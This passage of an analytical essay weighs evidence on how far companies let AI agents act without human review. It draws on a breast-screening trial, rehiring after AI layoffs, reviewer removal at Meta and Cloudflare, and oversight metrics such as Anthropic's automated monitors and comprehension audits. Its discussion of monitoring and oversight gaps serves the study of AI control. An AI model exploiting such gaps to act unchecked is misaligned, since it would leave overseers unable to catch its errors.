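A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening is an example of a sound test. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared this with an AI-supported process by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to one or the other. In the AI group, software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and highlighted suspicious areas for them.

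The radiologists working with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for those without it. Both groups cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer, so the AI group did not find more cancers simply by raising more alarms. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the reading workload, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). That fits the design. According to the review article *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of scans went to a single reader, so 100 scans took about 110 readings instead of 200.

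The trial is convincing mainly because the researchers also counted the cancers that screening missed. They followed the women for two years and recorded interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. An interval cancer is like a wrong refund that got past the reviewers, except that it usually comes to light without a complaint. The AI group had 82 interval cancers, compared with 93 in the other group, and its rate was 12% lower.

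A difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate of interval cancers up to 20% higher with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI process narrowly passed. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI support did not make this outcome much worse, but weak evidence of an improvement.

Random assignment also matters, because it gave both processes the same mix of easy and hard scans. The figures for Meta's RADAR system do not come from a randomized comparison.

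Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening than those in the other group, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared later, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may have helped some women and led others to have treatment they didn't need, but the detection rate doesn't show how many women were in each group.

At least one radiologist still read every scan. Gommers told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". The trial tested removing the second reader from most scans while giving the remaining reader better tools. It can't show what would have happened if the hospitals had dropped the second reader without the highlighting, or had let the software clear low-risk scans alone. The radiologists were also fairly experienced, and the trial covered one country, one AI system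 and one type of mammography machine.

A company could use the same design at little cost. For a few months, the shop could let its agent issue a random half of the refunds without review, keep the reviewers on the other half, and have an auditor sample both. It would need to decide beforehand how many extra errors it would accept, and run the test while it still employed the reviewers.

### What happened at Ford and IBM

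Without tests like this, people often judge a cut by whether the company reverses it. Commonwealth Bank withdrew its 45 job cuts, and Klarna went back to recruiting people for customer service. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* (July 2026) grouped the bank with Ford and IBM as companies rehiring for roles that AI couldn't handle, though neither Ford nor IBM fits that description well.

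Ford brought back some veteran engineers, but none of the accounts cited here gives their number or shows that Ford had dismissed them to make way for AI. *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Checks Fall Short* (Politis) says that the carmaker replaced human inspectors with AI, found that it didn't work and rehired more than 300 veterans. But Ford's own statement, added to *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* (Rosenholtz) after publication, says that the company gained more than 350 experienced specialists "through internal promotions or new talent". The Australian trade publication GoAuto likewise wrote that Ford had brought back, hired or promoted them over three years. Some of the 350 had therefore never left. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) says that others had previously worked for Ford or its suppliers.

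Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, admitted that the company had wrongly believed that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product, and that it had paid too little attention to its most experienced engineers. Those engineers now train younger staff, reprogram the AI tools and run compulsory weekly reviews of designs before they reach the factory. Ford has therefore added human checkers while keeping the AI. More than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants inspect details such as hose connections and alert an operator to correct any faults.

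Ford's results show why a year can be too short to judge quality. In 2026 Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in JD Power's survey of initial quality, Rogelberg reports, but it still expected more than $1 billion in warranty and material costs that year. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, called those costs a lagging measure and could not say when recalls would start to fall. A recall may involve cars that Ford built long before the specialists arrived. Rosenholtz noted that Ford was heading for fewer recalls in 2026 but possibly more recalled vehicles, so the trend may depend on which of the two is counted.

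The specialists don't account for all of the improvement in ranking either. Ford put engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality under one leader in 2023. It also began taking apart one new engine a day at each of its engine plants, up from about one every three months, according to TopGir's *Ford destroys one new engine every day*. This is a sampling audit, so doing it more often finds faults sooner. If one engine in 20 had a certain fault, a plant would take five years on average to find it at the old rate, but about a month of working days at the new one. Guessing Headlights' *Ford Is Tearing Down Engines Every Day* reports that engineers found a badly fitted piston clip this way. According to Ford, warranty measures for vehicles up to three months old have improved since the daily inspections began.

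The evidence on IBM is weaker. Al Habtoor Research Centre's *Fired by AI, Rehired by Reality* (2026) says that IBM automated about 94% of routine human resources (HR) requests, then planned to triple its US entry-level hiring because it could not safely leave the remaining cases to machines. This is a second-hand account of IBM's reasoning, and it is odd because the hardest 6% of HR requests would seem to call for a few experienced HR staff rather than three times as many beginners. The case would count as a reversal only if IBM had cut particular jobs and then refilled them, and a general plan for entry-level hiring shows neither. A count of IBM's HR staff before the automation, just after it and now would show whether that happened.

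### Surveys of regret and rehiring

Two of the most quoted figures on rehiring are forecasts. In February 2026 the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles. This prediction is easy to mistake for a survey result because the same announcement cites a survey of 321 customer service leaders. Gartner reported that 20% of those leaders, about 64 people, had reduced their staff because of AI, but not how many of them had rehired. Forrester, a competitor, expected half of AI-attributed layoffs to be "quietly reversed", with the jobs returning offshore or at lower wages. The public summary of Forrester's *Predictions 2026* gives no sample or method for this forecast.

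In September, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029 companies would need to rehire 30% of the employees they had laid off because of AI. This is compatible with its earlier prediction, which was about the share of companies that would rehire, not the share of employees. If ten companies each lay off 100 people and five of them each rehire 60, half of the companies have rehired, but only 30% of the employees have been rehired.

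Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, surveyed 1,163 senior leaders in eight countries (*55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant*, 2025). Of these, 39% had made people redundant because of AI, and 55% of that group said they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies. That is about 250 people, or 21% of the whole sample. A wrong decision could mean cutting too many jobs, cutting the wrong ones or moving too slowly. ITPro reports that Forrester also gave 55% as the share of companies that regretted cutting staff in favour of automation. Forrester may have been repeating Orgvue's number, so it would be unwise to count the two as separate findings.

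Small subgroups make some of the rehiring figures less precise than they look. Orgvue's *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026) reports that 32% of organisations that made redundancies in the hope of saving money with AI had to rehire staff. Orgvue surveyed 300 US HR managers, but only some of their organisations had made such cuts. If 100 had, the 32% would represent 32 organisations and have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

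The staffing firm Robert Half surveyed about 2,000 hiring managers, and accounts differ on what its rehiring figure measures. According to IBTimes UK, it is the share of managers who had since rehired, among those who had cut a job because of AI. Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* says three in ten employers cut positions after adopting AI and later added them back, which reads as a share of all employers. The IBTimes UK version is more plausible, because if 30% of all employers had cut jobs and rehired, cuts due to AI would have to be far more common than most surveys of executives suggest. Most of these results don't bear directly on checkers, but the technology site TechSpot also reports that 38% of the managers had underestimated the need for human quality control.

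Headlines can also misstate what a survey asked. CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds* (2026) describes a poll of 600 HR leaders by Careerminds, which sells career support for laid-off staff. Only 8.4% said their AI restructuring had delivered what it promised and that they would repeat it without changes. The headline counts everyone else as regretting the layoffs, including a manager who would repeat them with longer notice. In the same poll, 12.3% said the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved, which is much closer to what most people mean by regret.

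These firms all stand to gain from the message that companies cut too fast. Robert Half earns money when employers hire, Orgvue's software is meant to help them plan cuts better, and Gartner and Forrester sell advice on the same decisions. Their interest probably influences which questions they ask and which answer they put in the headline, though it doesn't make the answers false.

Personnel records give a much lower number than the polls. Visier's *Layoff Boomerangs* analysed data on 2.4 million employees at 142 organisations and found that employers eventually rehired about 5.3% of the people they had laid off. In the Careerminds poll, 68% of organisations had refilled at least a quarter of the roles they cut. Part of the gap arises because Visier, which sells workforce analytics, includes layoffs for every reason and counts only people who return to their old employer, not new hires who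 fill the same roles. The 5.3% is therefore too low as an estimate of how often companies refill jobs, while the polls rely on what HR leaders remember and choose to say.

Even an accurate count of reversals would be weak evidence of how well agents work, because some companies cut jobs before they have an agent to do them. In Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030*, an analyst writes that clients often ask how to replace a fifth of their staff with AI, and that nine times in ten they have no tested application ready. Companies that already have one are less likely to call for help, so the true share without one is probably lower. Still, a company that cuts jobs too early may have to rehire even though no agent has failed. Cuts also don't seem to go with success. Fortune (2026) reports a Gartner study in which companies with high returns from AI had reduced their workforce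 about as often as companies with low ones.

### What a rehire means

Suppose the shop dismissed its six refund clerks in January and hires three people in October. The agent may have made too many mistakes, in which case the new clerks will issue refunds as the old ones did. Or the shop may have grown. If refunds have doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 a month, the shop has a quarter as many clerks per refund as before, and the agent still does most of the refund work. The shop may also want people for new work, such as sampling the agent's refunds and writing tests for it.

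The duties in the old and new adverts usually show which of these has happened, especially alongside the number of refunds per person. Searching by job title won't be enough if Gartner is right that companies will bring the work back under other names. A new auditing job also matters in itself because it means a person is checking the agent's work again, though perhaps only after the money has been paid.

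If the shop hires nobody, that proves very little. A contractor may be doing the work, or the remaining staff may be doing it in unpaid overtime. The shop may be unable to afford new clerks, or its managers may not want to admit a mistake. They may not know they have made one. With recorded errors down from 240 to 100, they would see no reason to hire anyone back, even though 300 customers in every 10,000 received the wrong amount.

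## Comparing the removal of reviewers with rising use of agents

The last step is to decide how far each piece of evidence should change one's estimate of how much agents do unsupervised. This requires a claim precise enough to be true or false, such as "most actions by a department's agents take effect before a person checks them." Companies seldom publish that share, so readers must infer it from what companies do announce, such as a jump in agent use or the departure of people who checked work.

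*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to track how far AI companies automate their own research. It distinguishes between the oversight that work needs, the oversight an organisation has the capacity to do, and the oversight it carries out. More agent activity increases the need, and fewer reviewers reduce the capacity. Neither the amount of agent activity nor the number of reviewers directly measures how much checking takes place, because a company with plenty of reviewers can still skip reviews to save time or money.

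### The case for reviewer removal

Agent use can rise a great deal while people go on checking the output, so growth in code alone is weak evidence that review has stopped. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared open-source AI projects in early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the same projects in the nine months to June 2026. By the later period, the median regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code. Someone other than the author still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, roughly the same share as before. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor.

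Agents can also work more hours than people and still need people to steer them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Employees can inflate a usage count, too. According to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week and began tracking the tokens they used (the small pieces of text that AI models process) on internal leaderboards. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Financial Times reports that staff ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the ranking. Amazon had told them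 that token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching anyway. The company later dropped a ranking called Kirorank. heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, told staff it had begun with "good intentions" but had added to costs.

An employee at Meta built a similar ranking, "Claudeonomics", which gave heavy users titles such as "Token Legend", according to Fortune (2026). Roytburg's article puts total use at more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million for each of Meta's 85,000 employees. Some of that use was surely productive. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told Forbes that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and had become five to ten times as productive. But an outsider who sees only the total can't tell how much of it came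 from work like that engineer's and how much came from pointless tasks that people ran to win a title.

Dismissing reviewers is a harder signal to fake than heavy use of agents. The company pays severance, loses people who know where mistakes tend to occur, and has to deal with the errors they would have caught. Heavy agent use also costs money. OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay. This suggests that OpenAI values the agents' output, but that output could be worth the money even with a reviewer in place. Dismissing the reviewer makes sense only if the company thinks the review is no longer worth its cost.

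### When dropping a review pays

A review is worth its cost when

c × e × L > k

where c is the catch rate (the share of errors that the reviewer finds), e is the agent's error rate, L is the company's loss from each error that gets through, and k is the cost of one check. A company that wants to save money should therefore stop reviewing once the error rate falls below

k / (c × L)

Suppose the online shop spends $4 to review each refund, reviewers catch 60% of errors, and each wrong refund that gets through costs the shop $200. Review then breaks even when the agent gets 4 / (0.6 × 200), or 3.3%, of refunds wrong. If the agent gets 2% wrong, reviewing 1,000 refunds costs $4,000 and prevents 12 errors worth $2,400, so the shop loses $1,600 by reviewing them. If it gets 5% wrong, the same review prevents 30 errors worth $6,000, so the shop saves $2,000.

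An outsider can run this reasoning backwards. If the shop stops reviewing, it presumably believes that the agent errs less than 3.3% of the time, and it has better records than anyone else. However, this works only if the outsider knows the other numbers in the formula:

| Conditions at the shop | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| $4 check, 60% catch rate, $200 loss | 3.3% |
| Reviewers catch only 10% of errors | 20% |
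| Customers bear three quarters of the loss | 13.3% |
| Waiting for each review costs the shop another $8 | 10% |

Each row after the first changes one condition and keeps the rest the same. The shop could therefore make the same decision with an agent that gets one refund in 40 wrong or, if its reviewers were barely reading, one in six.

The company may also misjudge its own loss per error. Suppose nearly all wrong refunds cost the shop $100, but one in a thousand exposes a flaw that fraudsters use to take $100,000. The average loss is then about $200. A shop that hasn't yet had a $100,000 loss will estimate the average at $100 and the break-even error rate at 6.7%, twice what it should be.

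The rule also treats all refunds alike. In practice, a company can keep reviewing risky items and stop reviewing the rest, as Meta does with low-risk code changes. Doing so shows only what the company believes about the low-risk items.

### How far to move an estimate

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the claim's earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

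This example starts with an estimated 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that most of a department's agent work goes unchecked. The probabilities in this table are illustrative because nobody has measured them, and readers can replace them with their own.

| Evidence | Probability if most agent work goes unchecked | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent use surges | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
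| A financially healthy company removes reviewers | 40% | 10% | 4 | 50% |
| A company short of cash removes reviewers | 50% | 30% | 1.7 | 29% |

Suppose 100 companies are all healthy, and 20 of them let most agent work through unchecked while the other 80 don't. Eight of the 20 remove reviewers, as do 8 of the 80, so half of the companies that remove reviewers let most agent work through unchecked. Agent use surges at 18 of the 20 and 48 of the 80, so only 18 of the 66 companies with a surge let most agent work through unchecked.

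A surge in agent use is weak evidence that a company's agents can work unsupervised, because such surges are common whether or not they can. Removing reviewers is weaker evidence when a company is short of cash, since it may cut them to save money whatever its agents can do.

The result depends heavily on the 10% figure for healthy companies. If 20% of healthy companies that still have people checking would cut reviewers anyway, perhaps because other employees took over the checks, the ratio falls to 2 and the estimate to 33%. If the people removed never checked agents' work, the ratio is close to 1. It therefore matters a great deal what the dismissed people did and who can stop the work now.

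Keeping reviewers is only mild evidence that a company supervises its agents. On the same figures, 12 of the 20 companies with unsupervised agents keep their reviewers, as do 72 of the other 80, so knowing that a company keeps its reviewers lowers the estimated chance that its agents are unsupervised from 20% to 14%. The share of work that people check can fall even as a company gains reviewers, as He and colleagues found.

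#### Why the two signals overlap

We can't multiply the ratio for the surge by the ratio for a healthy company's removal, which would give 6 and an estimate of 60%. Multiplying is valid only if the two signals are independent once we know whether the agents are supervised. Here, learning of one signal makes the other more likely even then, for several reasons.

When agents produce more output, each reviewer has more to read. Hurried reviewers catch less, so managers see less reason to keep them. If the company replaces them with AI reviewers, the replacements generate sessions and tokens too, which directly raises the usage count. An executive who wants to look advanced also has a reason to announce the removal of reviewers and the rise in agent use together.

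A better calculation uses the probability of a surge among companies that had already removed reviewers. If 95% of those with unsupervised agents reported a surge, and 90% of the rest did too, the surge adds a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06. The estimate then rises from 50% to 51%, not to 60%.

### Objections to relying on reviewer removal

Some reviews were a formality long before anyone cut them. If reviewers approved nearly everything unread, the break-even error rate was already high, and their dismissal reveals little about how often agents err. The dismissal is still evidence that the work is unsupervised, but the lack of supervision began earlier, when reviewers were approving work unread. Old review records can help show whether reviewers were reading the work. A team that sent back one refund in 50 was evidently reading some of them, whereas a team that sent back one in 5,000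 either had excellent work to review or wasn't reading it.

A company may also have automated the check instead of ending it. No person then checks the agents' work, but the company may be relying on the automated reviewer more than on the agent. Anthropic found, according to The Decoder, that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. If software at the shop catches a third of wrong refunds, and people would still catch 60% of the remainder, the agent's own error rate can be as high as 5% before human review is worth its cost. The shop could then drop its reviewers even though the agent had not improved. Anthropic's figure may understate the share of bugs an automated reviewer would catch in general, since these bugs had already got past whatever checks the company had at the time.

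The most serious objection to treating the removal of reviewers as a sign of good agents is that outsiders may bear the harm from errors, while the case for it assumes that the company does. We can answer this by weighing each removal according to who bears the loss. If an agent overpays suppliers, the company loses its own money, so removing the person who approves payments suggests confidence in the agent. But an insurer that removes its claims reviewers may not mind the errors, because customers bear the loss when an agent wrongly rejects their claims, and many never appeal. Fines, lawsuits and lost customers shift some of the loss back to the company, but often years later.

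Companies also make mistakes, as Ford and Commonwealth Bank both admitted. Removing reviewers shows what managers believe about the agents, and those beliefs may be false. The agents run unchecked either way, but only results after the cut can show how well they work. A fall in recorded errors is not reassuring if the people who recorded them have left.

Usage figures are available earlier than evidence that reviewers were removed, and they are easier to count. Software logs every session, and a company can report the total each month, whereas reviewers leave once and often under vague job titles. A company may also never have employed dedicated reviewers, as with StrongDM's team, so there is no removal to observe. Usage is therefore a good early warning, and readers can use a sharp rise to decide which departments to ask about, but they can't tell from it whether reviewers were removed.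 OpenAI makes a similar point about its own figures for code and experiments, which it calls relatively easy to measure but hard to interpret.

### Better measures

The most direct measure is the share of agents' work that a person checks before it takes effect. For code, software can calculate this from records that most companies already keep, as Bodkin and colleagues did for public projects. An average isn't enough, because a company could truthfully report that people review 80% of its changes while most changes from its busiest automated accounts go unchecked. In their data, 42 accounts used automated tools to submit very large numbers of changes, and the share reviewed by another person fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Part of that drop came from a changing mix of projects, since the median was 40% among projects active throughout. The researchers defined these accounts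 by volume, so some may run simple scripts instead of AI.

A high share can also include poor reviews. In Bodkin and colleagues' data, reviewers wrote less than half as many comments per thousand lines of code by June 2026 as in early 2024, whether or not the change showed traces of AI. They had far more lines to read, so they may have written as many comments in total, but much of the code got less attention. A useful report would therefore give the time spent on each review as well as the share reviewed.

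Outside software, the share is harder to measure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions, such as running a program or sending a message, by agents that its customers had built on its models. About 73% of the actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The share with a person involved fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, where checking is probably hardest. An AI model made these judgements and tended to overcount human involvement. But Anthropic can't see reviews that happen later in a customer's own systems, so the agents may have had more supervision than the data show. The figures are from late 2025 and early 2026.

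#### How often people step in

Companies that build AI often report the rate of human intervention, but it is an ambiguous measure of supervision. In the same study, new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Supervision therefore appears to fall with experience if measured by approvals, but to rise if measured by interruptions. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving every step. That is plausible, though they may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

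Inside Anthropic, human interventions fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes the fall in interventions more reassuring, because the fall alone could equally mean that people had stopped paying attention.

At the online shop, where a reviewer steps in only when she spots an error, the intervention rate is roughly the error rate times the catch rate. An agent that gets 3% of refunds wrong, with reviewers who catch 60% of the errors, produces interventions on 1.8% of refunds. If that falls to 0.6%, either of two things may have happened:

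- The agent improved, and now gets only 1% of refunds wrong. The share of wrong refunds that reach customers falls from 1.2% to 0.4%.
- The reviewers became careless, and now catch only 20% of errors. The share that reaches customers doubles to 2.4%.

Only a separate audit of finished refunds can distinguish between these. Bodkin and colleagues add that someone can intervene many times without understanding the work, by telling an agent to try again whenever the result looks wrong.

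#### Agents per supervisor

OpenAI tracks how many of its researchers run four or more agents at once, including agents that other agents have started. The number is rising, but a ratio of agents to people means little without information on how fast the agents work and how often they need a decision. One person can supervise twenty agents that each wait for approval twice a day but can lose track of two that act every second.

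The ratio becomes much more useful with the time needed for a check. Suppose the shop has two clerks who each spend seven hours a day reviewing refunds, at three minutes apiece. They can check 280 a day. If the agent issues 1,400, people can check at most 20% of them, whatever the procedure manual requires. In general,

highest possible share checked = reviewers × checks each can do in a day / items agents finish in a day

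A usage figure is most useful when compared with the number of reviewers. Either figure alone is weak evidence about supervision, but together they can rule out a company's claim that people check everything. The calculation requires a count of finished items, not tokens or sessions. It gives only the maximum number of items reviewers could check, because clerks with time to read every refund might still read none.

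#### Rules, defects and understanding

Chan and colleagues suggest publishing a list of the actions that AI systems may take, with the level of human approval each requires. This could be the quickest document to check for what an agent is allowed to do unsupervised. It would show, for instance, that a shop's agent can issue refunds of up to $200 alone but can't change a customer's bank details. However, the list would only describe the rules, and staff may approve actions without reviewing them even when the rules require it.

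Another of Chan and colleagues' measures would fill that gap. A company would randomly sample its agents' output, record what kind of human review each item had, and track the defects found later and their severity. If reviewed and unreviewed items of similar difficulty had the same defect rate, the review was probably adding little. They consider this one of the harder measures to introduce, partly because people disagree about what counts as a defect in complicated work.

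They also include headcount among their 14 measures, and say a fall could signal both more automation and less oversight. But they warn that headcount can change with funding, the job market or a company's strategy. It may even rise as AI does more, because human work becomes more valuable as long as some tasks still depend on people. This is another reason to treat the absence of job cuts as weak evidence.

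Bodkin and colleagues propose audits to test whether anyone understands the work. An independent examiner picks a piece of research and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, the company pauses any release that depends on it. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only one project in 20 would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. The method was designed for AI laboratories and nobody has tried it yet, but an insurer could do the same by asking its claims managers to explain twenty of their agents' decisions.

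#### What companies publish so far

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular public reports on how much AI research is done by AI and how well people can oversee the agents. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the first figures. In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and performed none of it fully autonomously. "Leads" means that AI completes most of a task while a person supervises and approves the output, so the increase is, by definition, in supervised work.

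According to the oversight figures, software does nearly all the monitoring. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions that month, and an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A second monitor flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and about 50 of those go to a person. These monitors look for dangerous behaviour, not ordinary mistakes, so the figure of 50 does not measure how much work people check. An employee may have read the code in many of the other records.

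Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor such figures, but the public may not see the evidence. The research organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let it state its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. An online shop has fewer such secrets and could publish the share of refunds that people check without revealing much.

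### Applying the test to Cloudflare and Meta

Cloudflare's rise in AI use should only slightly raise the estimated probability that its agents work unsupervised. The company sells AI tools, and Prince and Zatlyn describe it as its own most demanding customer, so its use would probably have surged whether or not people checked the results. If the probability of a surge is 90% when agents are unsupervised and 80% when they are supervised, the estimate rises from 20% to 22%.

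The job cut makes almost no difference for coding agents, where the ratio is close to 1, because Cloudflare kept nearly all the engineers who could review their work. Cloudflare's use of AI to review every change to production code is more relevant evidence, but how much it matters depends on whether an engineer also reads the changes.

For finance, the removal of auditors is somewhat stronger evidence. It doesn't look like a response to an immediate cash shortage, since departing employees were to receive the equivalent of their full base pay to the end of 2026, so the company would save little on their salaries before then. Angelo also reports a record number of open positions in areas that Prince expects to bring growth. But a ratio of 4 would be too high, because internal auditors mostly examine work after it has taken effect. A ratio of 1.5 or 2 seems reasonable, which would put the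 estimate for finance agents at 27% to 33%.

The cost rule gives little information about how accurate Cloudflare's finance agents are. An auditor who samples records is useful mainly because she finds weak controls, so the share of wrong entries she catches doesn't measure what the company gave up.

Meta's removal of risk reviewers is much stronger evidence of unsupervised operation than rising use of agents. The people who left had mostly reviewed products before launch, and Meta was not short of money. Someone who knew only that could reasonably raise their probability of unsupervised operation from 20% to about 50%. Meta's own documents justify going well above 50% for routine risk decisions, because they show that most launches no longer need an outside reviewer's approval. The job cuts add little to this evidence, since one would expect fewer reviewers after such a change. Protti's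 statement that experts double-check the AI's work in most cases is a reason to stop short of certainty. The 60 trillion tokens on the employees' leaderboard are irrelevant because token use doesn't show who approves a new feature.

Meta's decision is much weaker evidence that the AI finds risks accurately. The factors missing from the cost rule all favour dropping review, even if the AI makes many mistakes. Holding back a launch is expensive, and users bear most of the harm when a feature exposes their location or shows a child something violent. Privacy is a partial exception, because Meta has already paid a large penalty over it and could pay another. Ending human review of the privacy decisions most likely to bring another penalty would be better evidence of Meta's confidence in the AI than all the routine decisions it has automated so far.
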